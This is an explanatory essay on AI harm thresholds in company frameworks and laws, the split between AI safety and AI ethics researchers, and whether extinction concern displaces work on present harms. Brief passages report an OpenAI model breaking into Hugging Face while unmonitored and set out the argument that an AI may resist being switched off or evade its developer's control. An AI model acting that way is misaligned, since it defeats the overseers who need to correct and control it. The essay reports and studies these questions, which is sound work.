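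Even with manipulation added, the list of severe harms doesn't cover the chatbot's slight political lean. The lean is systematic, but it changes each user's views only a little, mostly through everyday conversations. Google DeepMind's threshold better fits a model that could persuade a large part of the electorate not to vote than one that makes everybody one per cent more sympathetic to a party.

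Anthropic addresses harms through its narrow *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a broader harm framework. In the policy's 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out because it didn't think people understood the capability well enough yet. Anthropic based this decision on measurability, whereas OpenAI's explanation relied mainly on severity.

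Anthropic's broader framework sorts effects into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and effects on individual autonomy. The chatbot's lean fits at least the last two, since it could distort public debate and influence people's decisions without their knowledge. Anthropic uses this framework to guide its usage policies, testing and enforcement. But a poor result on societal effects doesn't automatically stop a release, so including a harm in the framework may do little to delay a product.

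Anthropic also published a compliance framework for California's law in December 2025. It initially covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and Anthropic later added harmful manipulation. OpenAI made a similar addition to its own compliance document. Both companies probably made these changes more because of European rules than because they had changed their view of how severe manipulation is.

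### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

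New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same figures as California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the minimum at 100 people, and older articles give that number, but later amendments lowered it.

California's thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's minimum is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for money. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as catastrophic in California but would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. The gap may matter less in practice, because OpenAI's safeguards depend on what a model can do, and the same safeguards would often prevent smaller attacks.

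The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by a model's reach and partly by its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", with no minimum number of casualties. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements, names four such risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence that people can't reasonably detect.

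| Framework or law | Minimum harm | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Listed, without tiers |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe scale", with no number | Listed, with a threshold |
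| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Not among the three kinds of incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same figures as California | Not among the kinds of incident |
| EU code of practice | No number | One of four named risks |

California's law would not cover the chatbot's lean even if its threshold were lowered from 50 people to five, because the harm must come from a "single incident." A lean works through millions of separate conversations, and no court could pick out one of them as the incident.

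A value skew is more likely to count as severe under the European code, although the case is still hard to make. The code describes manipulation as "strategic", which suggests that somebody or something is pursuing a goal, so a skew that arose by accident in training may not fit. But companies that sign must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the code specifies, including risks to society as a whole, and they should consider discriminatory bias among the tendencies of their models. A company could therefore decide that a widespread value skew is a systemic risk, but the decision would be largely its own.

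### The UK institute's new name

The UK government also changed which harms its AI specialists should study. When it launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised work on the whole range of risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and directed it toward serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

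The institute's launch announcement named bias, which is hard to reconcile with the government's position that the institute had always had this focus. That position is more convincing as a description of what staff mostly did, since testing the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities was central to their work from the start.

The examples in the new remit are linked by crime and national security rather than simply by a higher threshold of harm. A single fraud or case of child abuse harms far fewer people than OpenAI's definition requires. A company breaks no criminal law by selling a chatbot that leans slightly left or right, so the lean is outside the institute's main concern for a different reason than in California.

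### What high thresholds are good for

OpenAI sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". In August 2026, for example, after the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra, it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company could hardly do all this for every harm its models might cause, and if it promised to, it would probably weaken the promise.

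High thresholds are also easier to enforce. A court can count deaths and estimate damage, but a regulator penalizing a model's political lean would first have to define political neutrality. Many people who dislike the lean would object even more to a regulator making that decision, and in the United States the penalty would face First Amendment objections.

Numerical thresholds define which harms count as severe more clearly than they define what a company must do about them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague". OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but according to the post, nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision after hearing from an internal advisory group.

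Another objection is that a threshold for single incidents can miss a large total. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, each in a separate conversation, no incident would come near 50 deaths, so the total wouldn't count as catastrophic under SB 53, while one AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people would. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for suicidal users. That is a fair answer, but legislators wrote the law after families had come forward, and people are unlikely to come forward about a lean in a chatbot's answers that hardly anyone notices.

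Politicians sometimes act on a language model's political lean without any evidence of severe harm. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US government agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order responded to complaints about "woke" AI, and it covers the models agencies buy, not those the public uses. Political lean gets attention in this way mainly when a powerful group notices it and objects to its direction.

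Even a company that focuses on catastrophic risks can look for them in the wrong place. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. According to Constantin, it had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it wasn't monitoring that model. This partly supports Mowshowitz's complaint about covering only named and measurable risks, since OpenAI had no monitor running where it expected little danger.

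A company can keep a high threshold for stopping a release and still take on a lighter duty for less certain harms, such as developing an evaluation and publishing the results. OpenAI's Research Categories work roughly this way, covering capabilities that fail one of the five tests but might still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons there when it stopped tracking them. It left persuasion out of both the tracked and research categories because it judged that the risks don't meet its definition of severe harm. But if a very persuasive model could contribute to severe harm, even indirectly, persuasion would belong in the Research Categories too.

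## Did the existential and near-term labels divide AI safety from AI ethics?

The UK government could leave bias to the people already working on it. Researchers who study biased hiring software and researchers who study AI takeover mostly belong to separate communities, with their own conferences and funders, and many distrust each other. The labels "existential" and "near-term" describe this division and may have made it worse, but the two communities had other reasons to grow apart.

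### Separate beginnings

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the AI safety and AI ethics communities to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Ethics researchers came from work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They focused particularly on the people AI affects, and met at two new conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. Many safety researchers came from the effective altruism and "rationality" communities, whose members wanted to reduce existential risk.

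The two groups soon disagreed. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists". Baum thought the more important difference was between people who build AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, so presentists and futurists could be on the same side.

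Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar appeal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They called the communities "seemingly separate" and argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of problems as disconnected.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, traced the split to differences in how much uncertainty researchers would accept before acting and in what they counted as evidence. For example, some saw the failures of current AI systems as small-scale versions of future alignment problems, while others thought this stretched the evidence too far. Researchers also disagreed about whether policies written now would still matter once AI was far more advanced.

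Stix and Maas warned that a perceived split can become a real one, even when it starts from a misunderstanding. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

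Also in 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which became one of the ethics community's best-known papers. It criticized the race to build ever larger language models, which used a lot of energy and learned from web text that nobody could check properly and that overrepresented dominant viewpoints. The paper was therefore partly about value skew, although it did not use the term.

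Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists such firings among the ethics community's grievances, and adds that the companies responsible now often invest heavily in alignment.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In support, the letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors publicly objected that the letter ignored the harms AI was already causing.

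Roytburg and Miller count the broad support for a pause as common ground, since both communities wanted to restrain AI companies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* treats the reaction to the letter as a sign of a new identity-based conflict. Both descriptions fit, because people can want the same restraint and still object strongly to each other's reasons for it.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Some critics suspected the companies were trying to avoid scrutiny of their current products. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

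The companies had something to gain, since talk of extinction makes their technology sound powerful to investors and recruits. That is a good reason to question their motives, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. Many of the signatories were academics with no company to promote.

### Each community's case

Häggström, who sides mainly with the safety community, argues that somebody may soon build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to seize power. Unless its goals closely match human ones, it may pursue something else, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had a convincing plan for making the goals match.

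Much criticism of the safety community targets longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously. Häggström accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but thinks it is a roundabout way to persuade people. The simpler argument is that AI could kill everyone now alive within years, including the people whom biased hiring software already harms.

Safety researchers who argue this way need not think bias is trivial. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called replacement by a smarter digital intelligence the more serious threat, but said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, safety researchers hardly ever object to ethics researchers' work, but they do object when ethics researchers insist that talk of AI safety is harmful and should stop. He also complains that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely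 explain which step of the argument is wrong.

The ethics community's objection begins with who sets the priorities. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, argues that ranking harms by expected value is not neutral. The method favors harms that can be quantified and has no obvious place for a person's dignity or for a right that others may not trade away. It looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction, so putting extinction first seems uncontroversial.

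Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because doing so leaves only the question of how to align it. They want people to ask first what kinds of AI they want, who should build them and under what limits. They would involve parliaments, workplaces and the communities that AI affects in answering these questions.

This objection arises before the funder scores any of the three proposals, because the funder has assumed that the choice is its own to make. Someone who shares AlgorithmWatch's view might ask why a foundation should decide whether the chatbot's political lean matters, or why the company that sells the chatbot should decide what a neutral answer is.

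A safety researcher can correctly reply that a vote won't settle how likely an AI takeover is, and that a citizens' assembly would need the same estimates as a foundation. But this answers only part of the objection, because people who agree on the estimates can still disagree about what to do with them, and a few dozen grantmakers currently make most of those decisions about AI safety money.

Loi and colleagues go too far when they call genuine dialogue impossible as long as longtermist methods dominate. The astronomical-stakes argument puts extinction above everything else, but Häggström's simpler argument counts only people alive today. Loi and colleagues also take long-term risks seriously, and they describe a path to disaster that their opponents could study, in which human rights violations weaken democracies and leave them unable to cooperate against existential threats.

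### How often do they write papers together?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They labeled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They then labeled each author based on the scores of that author's papers.

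Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of these links joined authors from the same community. They also counted the steps between researchers, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors.

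| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. The ethics community is itself loosely connected, so the low figure for mixed pairs doesn't only reflect hostility between the communities. By seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for same-community pairs is one percentage point, which is small enough to be chance.

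The labels are also rough. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% are labeled mixed because their papers used keywords from both the ethics and safety lists. A mixed author may care equally about both fields, or may just have used the word "transparency" in a paper on robustness. "Political polarization" is on the ethics list and "value misalignment" is on the safety list, so a study of a chatbot's political lean could be labeled either way depending on its wording.

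A bigger problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two people who have written only safety papers, and always together, automatically get the same label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author by definition can't have co-written any of the papers, because a joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Any link across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author whom the calculation placed on one side. The method itself produces some of the 83.1%, and comparing it with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this, because shuffling separates people's labels from their papers.

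Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the communities as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist between any two groups in the network, because a few researchers write with a great many others.

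The study gives reasonable evidence that researchers in the two communities co-author papers less often than chance would predict. It doesn't show that four out of five researchers avoid the other side, and it can't show whether they read each other's work.

### Four ways to treat the other community

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers, rather than who co-wrote them. Only the ethics papers covered facial recognition, for example, or people who cannot challenge an automated decision, while catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" that attackers plant in a model appeared only in the safety papers.

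Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak regulation, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want a better benchmark to detect unfair treatment, while a safety researcher might want one to detect dangerous abilities. Some subjects have spread between the fields. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, began as a safety concern and now appears in ethics papers too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not have anyone independently check how they sorted the papers by risk.

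They also had a language model score each paper on engagement (how seriously it deals with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the other field's concerns into its own work). High and low scores on each give the four modes of treating the other field below. The counts leave out 19 papers without a full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
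|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |

In radical confrontation, a paper rejects the other field's whole way of seeing the problem, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume AI works better than it does. In compartmentalized coexistence, a paper puts the other field's concerns next to its own without examining them. In critical bridging, a paper works on a shared problem while openly acknowledging the disagreements.

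Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from the ethics community. But safety papers were hardly more open to ethics work, since about 95% of them did not engage with it.

Safety researchers who don't engage with AI ethics aren't necessarily hostile to it. The safety collection includes papers from laboratories such as Google Research and Meta, some on general machine learning subjects like continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrives. A researcher who writes such a paper may have no opinion about AI ethics.

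The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them by hand, and at first their answers matched the model's only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures are not fully independent. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If 5% of all the papers in that group were misclassified, the model missed about 170, more than the other three modes contain together.

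### What else keeps them apart

Neither study shows what caused the separation. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, four years after Crawford's complaint. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding and politics, even though they think these may be the main causes of open confrontation.

The most important cause of the divide may be a disagreement about facts. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, the communities arguably differed most in 2023 over whether AI could ever escape human control. Safety researchers generally expected that somebody would eventually build an AI that could, while ethics researchers thought this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% will choose different work from someone who puts it at one in a million, whatever labels they use.

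Different academic habits made this disagreement harder to discuss. Safety researchers sometimes went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. That was normal in their own community, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated. People also insulted each other, with some in the ethics community calling language models "spicy autocorrect" and some in the safety community calling ethical concerns dumb.

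Politics contributed too. Häggström speculates that people who see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace AI safety to a group of futurist movements that they connect with eugenics, which many safety researchers consider unfair. But some people on both the left and the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, so the division isn't simply political.

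Accelerationists, a third camp, think the main danger is too much regulation, and they have found allies among both safety and ethics researchers. In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Torres thinks safety researchers are the accelerationists' natural partners, because many safety researchers also want superintelligence once it is safe. Häggström would rather see safety and ethics researchers unite against the accelerationists.

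Grant funding gives people practical reasons to stay apart. Someone who applies to Humanity AI for a grant on civil rights and someone who applies to Coefficient Giving for a grant on AI takeover gain little by writing a joint proposal. Still, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute the division only to financial interests and competition.

There is little evidence that the labels themselves divided people. The AI safety and AI ethics communities had different origins and beliefs before the labels became common, and nobody seems to have tested whether researchers cooperate less after hearing them. The labels probably sharpened the division by making two sets of interests sound like alternatives. Prunkl and Whittlestone objected in 2020 that the labels described people's real priorities badly.

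The labels may do more harm to problems that fit neither. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found AI-driven polarization among the risks that concern the ethics community, and sycophancy among those that concern the safety community. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side, and leans further when its user does, involves both. Researchers in each field could reasonably assume the other was dealing with it.

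### Attempts at joint work

Stix and Maas suggested that the communities could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Such an agreement suits cases where the disagreement won't end soon and the problem is urgent. Countries with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

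The AI ethics and AI safety communities could both support a law that lets outside auditors test chatbots, even if AI ethics hopes to catch discrimination and AI safety hopes to catch deception. Agreeing on how to divide a fixed budget is harder, because money spent by one community is not available to the other.

In 2023 AI safety and AI ethics researchers met informally alongside two conferences, including the ethics community's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford hosted a workshop on "sociotechnical" AI safety, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them.

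The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both fields, published Roytburg and Miller's study in the proceedings of its second conference, in 2026. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly.

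Such a benchmark could expose conflicts that researchers in either field would miss on their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers they found dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Bridging papers often mentioned discrimination as a harm but were less likely than disengaged papers to offer a method for reducing it.

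Some people don't want more bridging between AI safety and AI ethics. A few reject the idea that both sides have something to offer, and some ethics researchers want the safety community to admit, before that happens, that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favor bridging, accept that it could weaken regulation if people hide real disagreements for the sake of unity.

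Safety and ethics researchers have cooperated most on which values an AI system should have. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. These bridging papers typically applied a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. A project to correct the chatbot's political lean would fit this pattern. Safety researchers could supply methods for changing the model's answers, and ethics researchers could help set up a fair way to decide what those answers should be.

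## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that fear of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, that it takes money from people working on those harms, and that it leaves less room for them in law and policy.

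People who argue that concern about extinction diverts attention from present harms usually think an AI takeover is very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might consider the same shift in attention sensible triage. Evidence from surveys, budgets and laws can therefore show whether a shift happened, but not whether it was a mistake.

### What people worry about

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the best explanation of how concern about extinction might distract the public. People have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, it may displace surveillance or biased decisions.

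In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this question in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

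The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The values in the last column are corrected for this, and researchers usually treat those below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
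| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
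| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe and, in Study 1, of immediate harm too. The only result that supports the distraction claim comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses statistical significance. Study 3 didn't reproduce this. Its published figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. People in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

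However, participants can give both extinction and bias a ten, while editors and ministers have to divide limited space and time between issues. The participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, which is very different from following the news for two years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes made a similarly careful claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

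A student project with 82 respondents had similar results. People who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it slightly more. The sample is so small that this adds very little evidence.

Extinction clearly did not dominate news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks ranked first of six categories, and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. "Societal" is a very broad category, so it was likely to rank high, and nobody knows how much coverage societal risks would have received without the extinction stories.

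Extinction may also draw less attention than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organizations, found that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more.

### Where the money would otherwise go

The funder with three proposals can pay for only one, so if it chooses takeover research, the study of biased hiring software gets nothing. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in 2023 that the same thing happens on a larger scale. Buolamwini said that when people call hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones, they shift resources and lawmakers' attention away from present harms.

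But few large donors choose from that list of three. Coefficient Giving pays for AI safety out of its budget for global catastrophes, so if its staff stopped worrying about takeover, they would probably move the money to pandemics before they considered software used in hiring. Richards and colleagues partly agree that AI competes with other catastrophes, since they also worry that concern about AI extinction will crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Humanity AI's money comes from elsewhere. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its members as including supporters of the humanities, such as Mellon, and foundations that tackle inequality, such as Ford. These members had little existing funding for research on AI takeover to cut or expand.

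An analysis from late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, was an early attempt to check whether any of this displacement had happened. It looked at five kinds of evidence:

- **New policies:** American policymakers were still dealing with bias, fraud and privacy.
- **Google searches:** interest in most AI ethics researchers and organizations held steady or rose after extinction became news in spring 2023. A statistical model put the effect of interest in extinction close to zero for most topics, with a moderate fall for copyright and a moderate rise for the Algorithmic Justice League.
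- **Twitter followers:** prominent ethics researchers, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers at least as fast as before.
- **Grants:** the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.
- **Environmentalism:** worry about climate change doesn't seem to have made people forget about air pollution, though rich countries had mostly brought that under control first.

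Each of these pieces of evidence is weak. The search model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing else affected searches for both extinction and ethics, which is implausible for the months after GPT-4 came out. Bender and Whittaker were publicly attacking the extinction warnings, so their new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in biased software. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, and the analysis appeared only about half a year after the extinction statement, so any effect on grants may not yet have been visible.

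The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, received about $330,000 a year from the Ford Foundation under a 2021 grant and $550,000 a year under a 2023 grant. Ford's *General Support* page lists another $1.25 million for the 21 months to September 2026, or about $710,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a 2025 grant worth about $440,000 a year, down slightly from $500,000 a year in 2021. Humanity AI gave DAIR another $500,000 in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation.

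Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, has a longer record. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute* compiles its tax filings:

| Year ending in May | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $7.2 million |
| 2019 | $6.9 million |
| 2020 | $6.5 million |
| 2021 | $6.2 million |
| 2022 | $3.3 million |
| 2023 | $5.9 million |
| 2024 | $5.9 million |
| 2025 | $6.6 million |

Data & Society's worst year for revenue ended six months before ChatGPT came out, so the extinction debate of 2023 can't explain it. Revenue has since doubled, but it is still below the 2018 figure, even before adjusting for inflation. The organization's income also depends heavily on a few funding decisions. Its *Financial Statements* (2026) show that three donors supplied about 64% of its revenue in the latest year. Humanity AI has since awarded $3 million for the AI Civics project, almost half of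 that year's revenue.

A supporter of the distraction claim could fairly say that these organizations should have grown much faster. Interest in AI grew rapidly after 2022, and Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Data & Society's revenue rose by 13% in its latest year. Ethics groups may therefore have a shrinking share of the money for work on AI's harms. But they can have a smaller share of a growing total without losing grants. To show displacement, someone would have to find donors who would have funded ethics work if they hadn't become worried about extinction.

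Other resources, such as researchers' time, are easier to divert than donors' money. A graduate student who spends five years on deceptive models can't also spend them on credit scoring. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article about elite universities' fixation on "the AI apocalypse", in which critics complain that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe and exclude many others. That may well be true of some campus groups, but we can't infer from it what their members would have done otherwise. Many might have gone into finance or ordinary software engineering.

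The best evidence of displacement comes from companies, where one research director may have to divide a fixed number of staff between alignment and bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to bias declined. By the end of the period, only the academics were still working on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

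This pattern fits Buolamwini's argument, but Strauss and colleagues attribute it to commercial incentives. A company gains little by publishing evidence that its product harms people, especially when the evidence might help somebody sue. The study's "alignment" category also includes the ordinary training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, which a company would pay for even if nobody there worried about extinction. Strauss and colleagues could count only published papers, and companies increasingly keep their findings private. The study shows that bias research lost ground inside companies, but not that fear of extinction was the cause.

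### What lawmakers found time for

Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year. They argue that rules written for a future superintelligence may also suit present problems badly. For example, a ban on publishing the most powerful models might make it harder for an AI to escape human control, but it could also strengthen the largest companies and make models harder to inspect. More time to legislate would not remove that conflict. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that talk of doom lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate and weakens calls for regulation.

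President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, when any distraction from present harms should have been near its worst. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from the most powerful models. Even Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both catastrophe and civil rights.

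California passed laws on present harms before it passed one on catastrophic risks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. He signed several bills on deepfakes the same year. In 2025 the state adopted both SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots.

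Swoboda and colleagues use the 2024 veto and the Biden order as evidence against the Distraction Argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the examples are easy to check. They show that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but not that work on one takes no time from the other. Legislators spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed and might have spent them on, say, biased hiring software.

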